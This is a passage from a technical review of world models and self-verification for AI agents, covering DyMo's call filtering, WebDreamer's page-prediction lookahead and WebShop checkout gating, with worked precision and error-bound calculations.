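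If every attempt at every prompt had the same 87.68% chance of success, pass^32 would be only 1.5%. The measured 67.11% means the model gets about two-thirds of the prompts right every time, and it nearly always gets some others wrong. Selection can only help with the prompts in between, where the model writes a correct call only some of the time. It turned about 11% of all prompts from unreliable to correct in all 32 attempts. It doesn't help when the model consistently misunderstands a customer's request, because all the candidates are wrong.

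### Reading the 93.6% accuracy

After supervised training, the model correctly predicted whether a call would pass or produce an error 93.62% of the time, but only 72.77% of the calls it wrote succeeded. Guo and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model can judge calls better than it can write them, and that its judgments can therefore improve the calls it writes.

The two percentages don't measure comparable things. A predictor that said "pass" every time would be right about 71% of the time. The value of the model's predictions lies in the errors it catches, and for those one has to look at the four possible outcomes. In the paper's table they come to:

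| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 25.40% | 3.56% |
| Actually negative | 2.82% | 68.22% |

The numbers fit if "positive" means an error. If it had its more natural meaning, a call that passes, only 29% of calls would have passed, which contradicts a success rate of nearly 73%. On the first reading, 71.04% of the calls were correct, and the model accepted 96% of them (68.22 ÷ 71.04). It also accepted 12% of the wrong calls (3.56 ÷ 28.96).

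These shares determine how reliable the calls are once the model has filtered them. Let *p* be the share of calls that are correct, *t* the share of correct calls that the filter accepts, and *f* the share of wrong calls that it accepts. Out of all calls, a share *pt* is correct and accepted, and a share *(1 − p)f* is wrong and accepted. The precision, meaning the share of accepted calls that are correct, is therefore

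*precision = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)*

With *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, a filter that accepts half of the wrong calls (*f* = 0.5) has a precision of 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or 88%. If it accepts only a tenth of them (*f* = 0.1), the precision is 0.72 ÷ 0.74, or 97%. Filtering multiplies the odds that a call is correct by *t ÷ f*, so the first filter raises them from 4:1 to 7.2:1 and the second raises them to 36:1. For the supervised model, *t ÷ f* is about 7.8, which raises the share of correct calls from 71% to 95%.

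More samples don't raise this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that samples *c* answers, discards those its verifier rejects and picks one of the rest at random. If *s = pt + (1 − p)f* is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, the chance of submitting a correct one is

*(pt ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^c)*

As *c* grows, the first factor, the precision, stays the same, and the second, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, approaches 1. With *p* = 0.8, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, the system answers correctly 72% of the time with one sample and 85% with two, and no number of samples raises this above 88%. With one sample, the filter does worse than the 80% the system would get without it, because it rejects some correct answers and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar observed this with coding agents when a system had only one attempt.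 A verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of software problems it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Iyengar counts a refusal as a failure. For an agent that spends someone's money, a refusal is usually much better than a wrong call, so a filter can be worth using even with a single candidate.

### Refusing below 0.92

With the threshold of 0.92, the fully trained model had a precision of about 94.5%, which hardly changed with the number of candidates. The model refused 23.8% of requests when it had one candidate, and this fell to 13.3% as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set more often contains a call that scores above the threshold. Out of 100 requests, it would make about 72 correct calls and 4 wrong ones with one candidate, and about 82 correct calls and 5 wrong ones with the larger sets.

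Guo and colleagues report a true-negative ratio below 50% and conclude that the model refuses too often. Their ratio must be the share of refusals that were justified. The usual true-negative rate is the share of wrong calls that the model refuses, and a low value would mean that too many wrong calls were getting through. With one candidate per request, between 84% and 88% of calls are correct, depending on how one averages the categories. The model sends about 72 correct calls per 100 requests, so 12 to 16 correct calls must be among the 24 that it refuses. More than half of the refused calls were correct, so the conclusion that the model refuses too often is right.

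A strict threshold produces many such refusals even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated. A call with a 90% chance of passing scores below 0.92, yet if the model refuses ten such calls, about nine would have been correct. Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a refusal. If a wrong call does harm *W* and a refusal does harm *R*, sending a call with pass probability *q* is worthwhile when *(1 − q)W* is less than *R*, or *q > 1 − R ÷ W*. A threshold of 0.92 therefore makes sense if a wrong call is 12.5 times as bad as a refusal. That seems reasonable for booking a non-refundable flight, where a refusal means one more question for the traveller, but far too strict for checking a weather forecast.

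In the same figures, about 4 of the 12 to 16 wrong calls per 100 requests score above the threshold with one candidate, so *f* is between 0.27 and 0.34. *t* is between 0.82 and 0.85. The supervised model accepted only 12% of wrong calls, without such a strict threshold. So *t ÷ f* fell from 7.8 to about 3, and precision stayed near 95% only because reinforcement learning had improved the calls themselves.

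The supervised model's figures may be inflated if its training logs covered the test prompts. Another explanation is that reinforcement learning removes the mistakes that are easy to fix, many of which are probably also easy to spot, like a negative number of days, and leaves wrong calls that look right. Iyengar found a similar pattern in programming. Across 17 models, a fixed set of tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs from models that wrote correct programs more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A filter's error rates therefore need to be measured again whenever the model that proposes the calls improves.

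### One misconception in two roles

DyMo uses the same weights to write a call and predict its result, so the same misinterpretation of a request can affect both. Suppose a traveller asks on a Monday for a flight "next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week, but the model writes a call for the coming Friday. It then interprets the date the same way when predicting the result, and predicts a pass with a score of 0.97. Generating more candidates doesn't help if they all contain the same date, and the threshold doesn't filter out the call because its score is high.

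Self-verification sampling is good at removing random errors. If the model occasionally drops an argument, the other candidates will usually contain it, and the model will usually predict "error" for the faulty call. This fits the large gain in pass^32.

Other studies show that shared errors are common. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often the accepted answers were correct than the original answers. Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. More accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and the gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike.

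*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates this effect from general leniency. Six models judged the same collection of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. If the same odds ratios applied to tool calls, a filter that accepts 30% of other models' wrong calls would accept 50% of its own at the lowest ratio and 79% at the highest. For *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9, precision would fall from 92% to 88% or 82%.

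Using a second model as the judge would reduce the problem but not remove it. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, the vote reduced acceptance by a quarter. Voting helps only when most judges see the mistake, since a majority that shares the mistake will outvote the judges that catch it.

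All these judges were prompted general-purpose models, whereas DyMo trains its predictor on true results, including those of its own calls. If the model writes the wrong Friday during training and predicts a pass, the prediction loss corrects the prediction and the reinforcement learning loss can correct the call. That is a good reason to expect DyMo's predictor to have fewer blind spots than a prompted judge. But training can correct only the misconceptions that come up in the training prompts, and many remain, since 27–34% of wrong calls still score above 0.92.

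### Why the highest score can mislead

Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to favour calls the predictor has overrated, even when the predictor is right on average. Each score combines the call's quality with the predictor's error, so the highest score often goes to a call with a large error in its favour. Having more candidates makes such an error more likely.

Suppose 80% of the candidates are correct. The predictor gives 40% of the correct calls a score of 0.99 and the rest 0.95. It gives 70% of the wrong calls 0.50 and the rest 0.99. If several candidates tie, the program picks one at random.

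| Number of candidates | Chance that the chosen call is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 88.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% |
| 16 | 84.2% |

A second candidate helps because a correct call usually scores higher than a wrong one. With sixteen candidates, at least one almost always gets the top score of 0.99, so the chosen call comes from those with that score. Out of 100 candidates, 32 correct ones and 6 wrong ones score 0.99, so a call chosen from this group is correct 84.2% of the time (32 ÷ 38). Iyengar proves that, in general, as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest score, and the predictor's scores for other calls stop affecting it.

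This share varies. Iyengar tested picking the answer with the highest combined score against using language models as judges. Picking by score did clearly better on the mathematics problems, with 86–93% against about 81% for the judges. On the science questions it reached only about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

The effect is faint at most in DyMo's results. For prompts with reference calls, the success rate rose from 83.46% with one candidate to 88.03% with sixteen, then fell to 87.75% with 64. That drop is far too small to distinguish from chance, but the gains had clearly stopped. A developer can guard against overrated calls by testing several numbers of candidates on labelled examples and keeping the smallest that works well, which also takes less compute.

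### A checker's verdict is not a database

DyMo's selection step uses only the first marker of the predicted response, and its reported accuracy covers only pass or error. The term *world model* suggests more than this, namely something that keeps track of a changing environment, and the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls DyMo an "internal environment model". The training loss does cover the full response. In one training example for the Miami request, the marker is followed by a humidity between 62% and 78%. The model cannot know next week's humidity, and DyMo works equally well if it gets these numbers wrong.

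The benchmark also never requires the model to track changes of state. Each prompt stands alone, so an earlier call never reduces the seats available to a later one or adds a charge. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose single-turn tasks to keep a first study manageable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran DyMo as a baseline on longer tasks in *Choosing Before Acting*. Guo and colleagues' own experiments test whether a model can use a request, a tool description and a call to predict if a checker will accept the call. This is a narrower task than planning in a stateful environment, and it makes DyMo more a trained verifier than a simulator.

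A verifier of this kind can still prevent expensive mistakes. It can detect wrong argument types, missing values and unsuitable tools before a call runs, and these errors cause many failed calls. It cannot predict prices or seat availability, but an agent could run a fresh search for those.

Using DyMo at a live booking desk would raise another problem with its training data. BFCL-V2 returns "pass" only if the call matches what the user asked for, so a predicted pass can also be used to score the call. An airline's log doesn't record whether a booking matched the request, so a model trained on it would learn to predict a confirmation whether the call books the right Friday or the wrong one. To rank the two calls, the agent would need labels showing which past bookings were what the customer wanted, or a separate scoring function that compares the predicted booking with the request.

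## WebDreamer: predicting a web page before clicking

DyMo predicts whether a checker will accept a call. This helps little on a website, where almost any click is valid and the agent needs to know where it leads. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, has a language model describe how the page would change after each possible click. A language model then rates how far each change would take the agent towards the user's goal. The tool calls are browser actions, such as clicking a link, typing into a box or opening an address. Some of them change state. For example, an agent on Amazon could submit an order or alter the user's privacy settings.

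### From a screenshot to a click

WebDreamer repeats these steps:

1. The policy, GPT-4o, looks at a screenshot of the page and proposes actions. The program samples it many times and keeps the most frequent proposals.
2. A language model removes proposals that are very unlikely to help. Its prompt asks it to keep indirect actions that might be useful later, and always to keep at least one.
3. The world model describes in words what each remaining action would add to the page, remove from it or change.
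4. GPT-4o rates each predicted outcome as complete, on track or incorrect, the scale used in the flight example, and the program averages the ratings.
5. The program executes the action with the highest average, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

The loop ends when the policy issues a stop action, the agent reaches its step limit, or the agent has repeated an action more than three times.

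In one shopping example, the candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" had the highest score, 0.8, so the agent did that and never tried the other two.

The scoring prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real website, and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. This gives some protection against implausible predictions from a bad world model. But the scoring function receives only the real screenshot and the predicted text, so it cannot detect a plausible prediction with the wrong price.

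For a planning horizon of two or more, another prompt proposes the next action based on the predicted page. The world model then receives the original screenshot again and a list of the actions and changes simulated so far. Gu and colleagues used a horizon of one in their main tests because it worked best.

### Training Dreamer-7B on random clicks

GPT-4o was expensive and slow as a world model because every step needs several predictions. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller one, Dreamer-7B, on data collected by a program that opened addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and took mostly random actions. The program was more likely to act on elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a menu it had opened, so that the data would include actions that depend on earlier ones.

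The program saved a screenshot before and after each action. Qwen2-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, compared the two screenshots and described what had changed. Filtering out failed actions, blocked pages and potentially harmful material left 3.16 million examples from 1.25 million web addresses. Clicks made up 84% of the examples, and the rest were hovering, typing and choosing from menus. Dreamer-7B, trained from the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B, learned to write that description from only the first screenshot and the action.

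A random walk over public pages rarely reaches a paid order, so the data probably contain few examples of the clicks that do the most harm when a prediction is wrong.

The team also trained three specialised versions, each with 25,000 more examples from one of the test websites. Together they solved 23.2% of the tasks on those sites, up from 21.9% for the general version. GPT-4o also solved 23.2%, although Gu and colleagues write that the specialised models surpass it. The specialised models solved one more task than GPT-4o on the classified-ads site and one fewer on the forum.

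### Computing the difference between two pages

Chae, Kim and colleagues built a similar agent at the same time (*Web Agents with World Models*, 2024). They wanted to prevent mistakes such as repeatedly buying a non-refundable flight ticket. Their world model reads each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and other elements. These outlines average about 4,000 tokens, and a typical click changes only a small part. A model trained to write out the whole next page would mostly learn to copy, so Chae and colleagues trained theirs to predict only what changes.

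To find the difference, a program pairs elements of the old and new pages by name, role and position, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs that match best overall. It then lists the updated, deleted and added elements, and a language model turns the list into a short description. WebDreamer also describes its predicted changes in words, but a vision model generated its training descriptions by comparing screenshots of sites across the web. Chae and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,000 transitions from the benchmark's own websites.

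On a sample of 200 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 22.0% of the time using predictions of how the page would change, compared with 14.5% using predictions of the full page. On all 812 tasks, with GPT-4o as the policy, choosing actions by their predicted outcomes raised the success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%.

### Success rates and waiting times

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 VisualWebArena tasks, which use copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. They also ran 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and all 104 from Mind2Web-Live, both of which use real websites. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its three middle columns show WebDreamer with different world models.

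| Benchmark | Reactive agent | GPT-4o | Dreamer-7B | Untrained Qwen2-VL-7B | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6 | 23.6 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 31.0 | – |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 19.2 | – |

Tree search was possible only on the copies, which the team could reset.

WebDreamer with GPT-4o solved 14 more tasks than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and 5 more on Mind2Web-Live. The samples are small, so chance could explain any one of these gains. Across all three benchmarks, however, successes rose from 88 to 118 out of 437 tasks, which would be unlikely by chance. Tree search solved only six more tasks than WebDreamer, too few to say which is better.

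The difference in speed is much clearer. On the shopping tasks, the reactive agent took 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. WebDreamer and the reactive agent both needed 4.5 real actions per task, so simulation added about 20 seconds per action. Tree search needed 11.4 real actions, many of them to explore or go back. Chae and colleagues found a similar gap on WebArena, where their agent took 140 seconds per task and tree search took 748. Tree search solved 19.2% of those tasks and their agent solved 16.6%.

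### Ranking the same clicks without simulation

On the shopping tasks, most of WebDreamer's improvement over the reactive agent came from simulating the candidate actions, rather than just considering several of them. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the world model and having GPT-4o score the actions directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. Removing the filter in step 2 also hurt performance, because the agent then simulated irrelevant actions, and those predictions added noise to its choice.

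In later experiments, predictions also helped, though proposing and ranking several actions helped slightly more. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) compared three agents on WebArena-Lite, a shorter version of WebArena, all with GPT-4o as the policy. The reactive agent solved 13.9% of tasks. Proposing five actions and ranking them without predictions raised this to 21.8%, and adding predicted outcomes raised it to 28.5%.

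Predictions help only if they are good enough. In a 200-task sample, Chae and colleagues' agent succeeded 18.0% of the time without predicted pages and 22.0% with their trained world model. When they replaced that model with GPT-4o-mini prompted with two worked examples, the agent succeeded 17.5% of the time, no better than without predictions. Qwen2-VL-7B, when not trained as a world model, also failed to improve WebDreamer's results on two of its three benchmarks.

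Even with perfect predictions, the model would still choose some wrong actions. Chae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the one correct action out of ten. It was right 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the real page that each action led to. The remaining mistakes came from judging the pages, which a better world model would not improve. Choosing among several actions also worked better than revising a single one. On map tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an agent that simulated several actions and picked the best succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 13.4% for one that saw the predicted result of its action and could revise it.

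### How often the predicted page is right

Tests of the world models give very different results. Chae and colleagues showed four language models a page, an action and two possible next pages, one of them real. The models picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. In a similar test in *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three models scored between 77% and 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was included in both tests, scored close to guessing in the first and 81% in the second. Both tests used WebArena pages and wrong answers that closely resembled the right ones, so the gap probably comes from the prompts and the choice of steps. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often a prediction will be right in use.

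Recognising the right page is also easier than describing it. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, each world model wrote a prediction of the next page, and a separate language model used only that text to tell the real next page from the page that another action would have produced. It chose correctly 74.5% of the time with Dreamer-7B's predictions and 49.4% with GPT-4o's, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o's predictions had still helped WebDreamer, possibly because WebDreamer only has to separate useful clicks from useless ones, so a vague description may be enough, whereas this test includes pairs of equally useful pages.

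The paper also introduces a world model trained directly on this matching test, with a reward whenever its description lets the judge pick the right page. This model scored 80.8%. A model trained on the same data to write out the full accessibility tree scored 47.8%, which is consistent with the poor result Chae and colleagues got with full pages.

For an agent that spends money, the type of error matters as much as the rate. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions by hand. Of these, 42% included something made up, such as products that the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how the page worked. In one, the agent typed a new search without deleting the old text, but the world model predicted results for the new search alone. A further 24% were true but too general to be useful, such as a prediction that the user would see a "comprehensive layout" of order functions.

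These errors may explain why their agent improved so little on shopping tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, its success rate there rose only from 18.8% to 19.3%, while on map tasks it nearly doubled. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shop has too many possible pages to learn, because every search returns a different list of products. A flight site has the same difficulty, as its results also depend on the date and the remaining seats.

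### Simulation with stronger agents

WebDreamer's results all come from agents of the GPT-4o generation, and the gains agents have made since then are much larger than the gains from simulation. *OpAgent* (2026) reports a 71.6% success rate on WebArena, compared with 16.6% for Chae and colleagues. On Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8%. Even SeeAct, a relatively simple agent, reached 42.3% on that benchmark with GPT-5, according to the *SeeAct* page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard. WebDreamer scored 37%, but on a subset of the tasks, so the comparison is rough.

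Whether simulation still helps these stronger agents is less clear. Mei and colleagues ran WebDreamer with three newer models on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software:

| Model | Plain agent | With WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about three points from WebDreamer on another set of OSWorld tasks and on WebArena. Mei and colleagues got larger and more consistent gains from their R-WoM system, which looks up tutorials for the software and gives them to the world model. R-WoM reached 49.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. WebDreamer's simulator seems to have lacked specific knowledge, such as which menu contains a command.

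*WebWorld* (2026) tested the same kind of lookahead with a world model trained specifically for the web. The model outperformed GPT-5 in that role, but lookahead brought only limited gains, and the paper concludes that world models are more valuable for producing training data.

### Why looking further ahead made WebDreamer worse

In two studies, WebDreamer did best when it predicted only one or two steps ahead. When Gu and colleagues extended its horizon from one step to two and three on Online-Mind2Web, its advantage over the reactive agent shrank. Mei and colleagues reran WebDreamer on other tasks and found that it improved at first but declined beyond two steps. Looking further ahead can help when an agent visits real pages instead of predicting them, because many clicks prove useful only several pages later. Koh and colleagues used tree search on real pages, trying up to five actions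 per page, and success on 200 VisualWebArena tasks rose from 32.0% at a depth of one to 37.0% at a depth of five.

Gu and colleagues traced the problem to the actions proposed inside the simulation. The language model tends to propose whichever action would complete the task, even if the predicted page has no button for it. The world model then usually predicts that the action works.

Suppose a traveller wants a flight, and the agent is choosing between clicking "Flights" and clicking "Gift cards". With a horizon of one, the agent compares a flight search form with a page of gift cards, so the choice is easy. With a horizon of three, the gift-card branch might continue with "click Search flights" and "click Book", even though the predicted gift-card page has neither button, and still end with a confirmed flight. Both branches then look successful, so their scores don't help the agent choose.

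More simulations would not fix this, because the same bias affects them all. R-WoM instead uses the scoring function to rank all the branches together, which can reveal small differences that a three-level scale misses. *WebWorld* also found that comparing outcomes in pairs worked substantially better than scoring them one at a time. But ranking cannot recover a difference that is missing from the simulations, so the predictions have to improve as well. With tutorials, R-WoM improved up to about three steps and then declined.

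### How prediction errors add up

Even without invented buttons, errors build up as the simulation gets longer. If each predicted step independently has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the probability that every step is correct is about 0.73 for three steps and 0.35 for ten.

This calculation treats every error as equally serious, but a wrong advertisement on a predicted page may have no effect on the agent's choice. A standard result in reinforcement learning instead limits the error in the score. Let *P* be the real environment's probabilities for the next state and *P̂* the world model's. The total variation distance between them is

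*TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σₛ′ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|*

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *P̂* assign to any set of outcomes. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a full flight and a confirmed booking. If the flight is full 20% of the time and the world model predicts 10%, the distance is 0.1.

Suppose that this distance is at most *ε* for every state and action, and that the only reward is 1 for success at the end. *VisualWebArena* (2024) scores its tasks this way. Let *V* be the real probability of success after *H* transitions and *V̂* the world model's estimate, with the same policy choosing the actions in both. Then

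*|V − V̂| ≤ Hε*

This follows from replacing the real transitions in a rollout with predicted ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes one set of probabilities by at most *ε* and nothing else, so it changes the probability of success by at most *ε*. After *H* replacements the whole rollout is simulated, and the probability of success has changed by at most *Hε*. For *ε* = 0.1 and *H* = 3, the estimate is off by at most 0.3. A slightly tighter limit, 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*H*, gives 0.27, the probability that at least one of the three steps above is wrong.

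The agent compares two such estimates, which can be wrong in opposite directions, so it can be sure of the ranking only if they differ by more than 2*Hε*. With *ε* = 0.1, that means a difference of more than 0.2 at a horizon of one and 0.6 at a horizon of three. If one click scores 0.9 and another 0.5, the agent can rely on the ranking at the shorter horizon but not at the longer one.

Real agents can do better than this limit because it describes the worst case, and many errors affect all candidates equally and cancel out in the comparison. They can also do worse, because the limit assumes that the scoring function always recognises success and that the policy acts the same way on real and predicted pages. The second assumption fails when WebDreamer's policy clicks buttons that the predicted page does not contain.

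With a short horizon, the agent makes fewer prediction errors, but the scoring function has to estimate whether a page that is "on track" will lead to success. The best horizon depends on whether the predictions or these estimates are less accurate, and for WebDreamer it was one step.

### Replanning after a real purchase

WebDreamer plans again from a new screenshot after each action, so errors in one simulation do not carry over to the next. If it predicted that clicking "Electronics" would lead to hard drives and the page shows only televisions, it can go back and try another category.

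A purchase is different because the agent sees the screenshot that reveals its mistake only after the shop has charged the card. As with the missed booking fee in the flight example, the agent can plan again, but it has already placed the order.

If one in ten of an agent's choices is wrong, and a task takes nine browsing clicks and one payment, the agent will make about one detour per task while browsing. One customer in ten will also end up with a wrong order, even if the agent recovers from every detour.

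WebDreamer treats the payment button like any other link. Its scoring favours paying over checking the total, because a predicted confirmation counts as complete and scores 1, while opening the basket to check the total counts only as on track and scores 0.5. The rule against repetition offers little protection because it stops the agent only after more than three identical actions, when the agent may already have placed several orders. A safer design would require stronger evidence before a payment than before an ordinary click, for example by having the agent read the final total on the real page first.

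## WebShop: simulating the checkout before paying

WebDreamer simulates every click and treats the payment button like any other. In *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated shop browses without simulating anything and consults a world model only when it is about to pay. If the model predicts that the purchase will succeed, the agent buys. Otherwise it goes back to shopping.

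In their survey, Li and colleagues call this kind of check a single-action gate, rather than a ranking of several candidates. Unlike in DyMo, the model that checks the purchase is separate from the one that chose it.

### A shop where one click is final

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the shop in *WebShop* from 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping requests. A typical request is for men's sleepwear with long sleeves and an elastic waistband, in the colour "multi 7" and size x-large, for less than $80. The agent can search, open products, choose options and go back, and the same search always returns the same results. Only the "Buy" button is final, because it ends the task.

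A program then scores the purchase:

*score = type × (matching attributes + matching options + price) ÷ (requested attributes + requested options + 1)*

Here *price* is 1 if the product is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and *type* lowers the score if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Suppose the sleepwear request counts as two attributes, two options and a price limit. The right product in size large scores 4 ÷ 5, which is a failure because only a score of 1 counts as success.

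The agent can read the price and options on the product page but can't see the program's list of attributes. Even the best human shoppers in the study succeeded only 59.6% of the time.

### Training on 70,000 shopping trips

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 3,930 training requests about 18 times each, producing 70,000 trajectories. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate the shop. Each model takes the earlier pages and actions, plus the agent's next action, and predicts the next page and whether the task has succeeded.

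The team kept the failed trips as well as the successful ones. GPT-4o succeeded on 29% of the test tasks, so if it did about as well on the training tasks, roughly 50,000 of the 70,000 trips failed. The world model needs these examples to learn which purchases to reject.

WebShop scores every purchase, so the training data also show how good each one was. DyMo would lack this information at a live booking desk, where the log doesn't record whether a booking was what the customer wanted.

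### Success with up to ten checks

Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of checks per task. The table gives success rates in per cent. Its last column comes from the 2025 preprint of *From Word to World*.

| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
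| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents did better with checks than without, at every limit on the number of checks, which would be unlikely if the checks had no effect. Most of the individual gains are too small to be certain, though. WebShop had 200 test tasks, but GPT-4o's unrounded percentages fit 32 successes out of 109 tasks without checks and 38 out of 109 with a limit of ten.

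Only GPT-4-turbo's gain is large, and it is hard to interpret because the two scores seem to cover different numbers of tasks. The score without checks is consistent with 25 successes in 141 tasks, and the score with four checks is consistent with 33 in 122. If the missing tasks were harder or easier than the rest, their absence accounts for part of the difference.

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) used the Qwen version of the same world model for ordinary lookahead, with five candidate actions at every step. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.0% on 200 tasks. The gain was slightly larger than GPT-4o's gain from up to ten checkout checks, but lookahead takes seven model calls per step, while the checkout check adds only one prediction per intended purchase.

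### Why strong agents gain little

Rejecting a purchase helps only if the agent then buys something better. As with DyMo, let *p* be the share of intended purchases that are correct, *t* the share of correct purchases that the world model accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The world model then rejects a share

*r = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)*

of all purchases. Suppose the agent's next choice after a rejection is correct with probability *q*, and the agent buys it without a second check. The success rate changes by

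*gain = rq − p(1 − t)*

The first term is the successes that come from second choices. The second is the correct purchases that the world model wrongly stopped.

If *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.25, an agent that is right 30% of the time gains 6.5 percentage points from the check. An agent that is right 65% of the time loses half a percentage point, because it makes fewer bad purchases for the check to catch and more good ones for it to wrongly reject.

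Very weak agents don't gain much either. GPT-4o-mini fails on 94% of tasks, so there are many failures to catch, but the agent rarely finds the right product on its second try. This fits what Li and colleagues observed, that agents of medium ability gained most.

The best agents may also have little left to gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already succeeds about as often as the human shoppers did, and some of its remaining failures may depend on attributes that nobody could infer from the product page. The world model was trained on thousands of scored purchases and may have learned some of the scoring program's quirks, which would raise the success rate in WebShop without making the agent better at shopping for real customers.

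### Why more checks can hurt

Five of the seven agents did best with a limit of two or four checks, among limits of up to ten. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking introduces extra reasoning errors. Their preprint explains more fully that each check changes the transcript the agent reads, which changes its behavior. The agent then gets into situations that are rare in the training data, where the predictions are less accurate.

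Two other effects probably contribute. An agent usually tries its best option first, so *q* falls with every rejection, and wrongly rejecting a correct purchase does more harm. Repeated attempts also give the world model more chances to accept a bad purchase, so an agent that proposes products until one passes may end up with one that the model overrates, much as picking the highest-scoring call in DyMo can favour errors.

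The evidence that extra checks do harm is weak, because GPT-5's fall from 53.8% to 53.3% amounts to about one task. The benefit more clearly levels off early for most agents, so a developer could start with a limit of two or four checks.

### How often the predicted page is exactly right

Li and colleagues measured fidelity in WebShop and four other text environments. They gave the world model the real history and the next action, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. ALFWorld simulates household chores, SciWorld simulates a school laboratory, and TextWorld is an adventure game. StableToolBench consists of single calls to more than 10,000 web tools. The middle column shows the best result among seven general-purpose models given three examples in the prompt.

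| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Fine-tuning improved results in every case, and adding more examples to the prompt did not match it. In WebShop, GPT-4o scored 71.2% with ten examples and 66.7% with fifty.

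The world model scored high on ALFWorld and SciWorld partly because both follow fixed rules, and partly because it received a description of the hidden starting state, such as what was inside ALFWorld's closed cupboards. The equivalent for WebShop would be the product catalogue, which the model didn't get. TextWorld's score understates the model's accuracy because the game can describe the same room in many ways.

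The StableToolBench errors are more worrying for anyone who wants to simulate read-only calls. In one example, a call looked up the international bank codes of Japanese banks. The real tool returned entries such as AEON Bank. The world model returned a list in the same format, but with invented banks and codes such as "01234567".

The model's tool responses still scored about 94% on average on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and its WebShop pages scored 98%. Li and colleagues warn that the score can remain high when a prediction contains the wrong product or made-up results.

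Some WebShop errors are easier to spot than a wrong price. In about 10% of cases the predicted page broke off just as the list of available clicks began, and in about 5% a long simulation degenerated into repeated text. A program can detect an empty list of clicks and request another prediction, but it can't detect a wrong price without looking up the real one.

### The consistency ratio

An exact-match score counts every error equally, including a wrong title for a product that the agent would never open. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether plans made in the simulation work in the real environment:

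1. The agent attempts each task in the real environment.
2. The agent attempts the same task with the world model in place of that environment.
3. A program replays the actions from the second attempt in the real environment.

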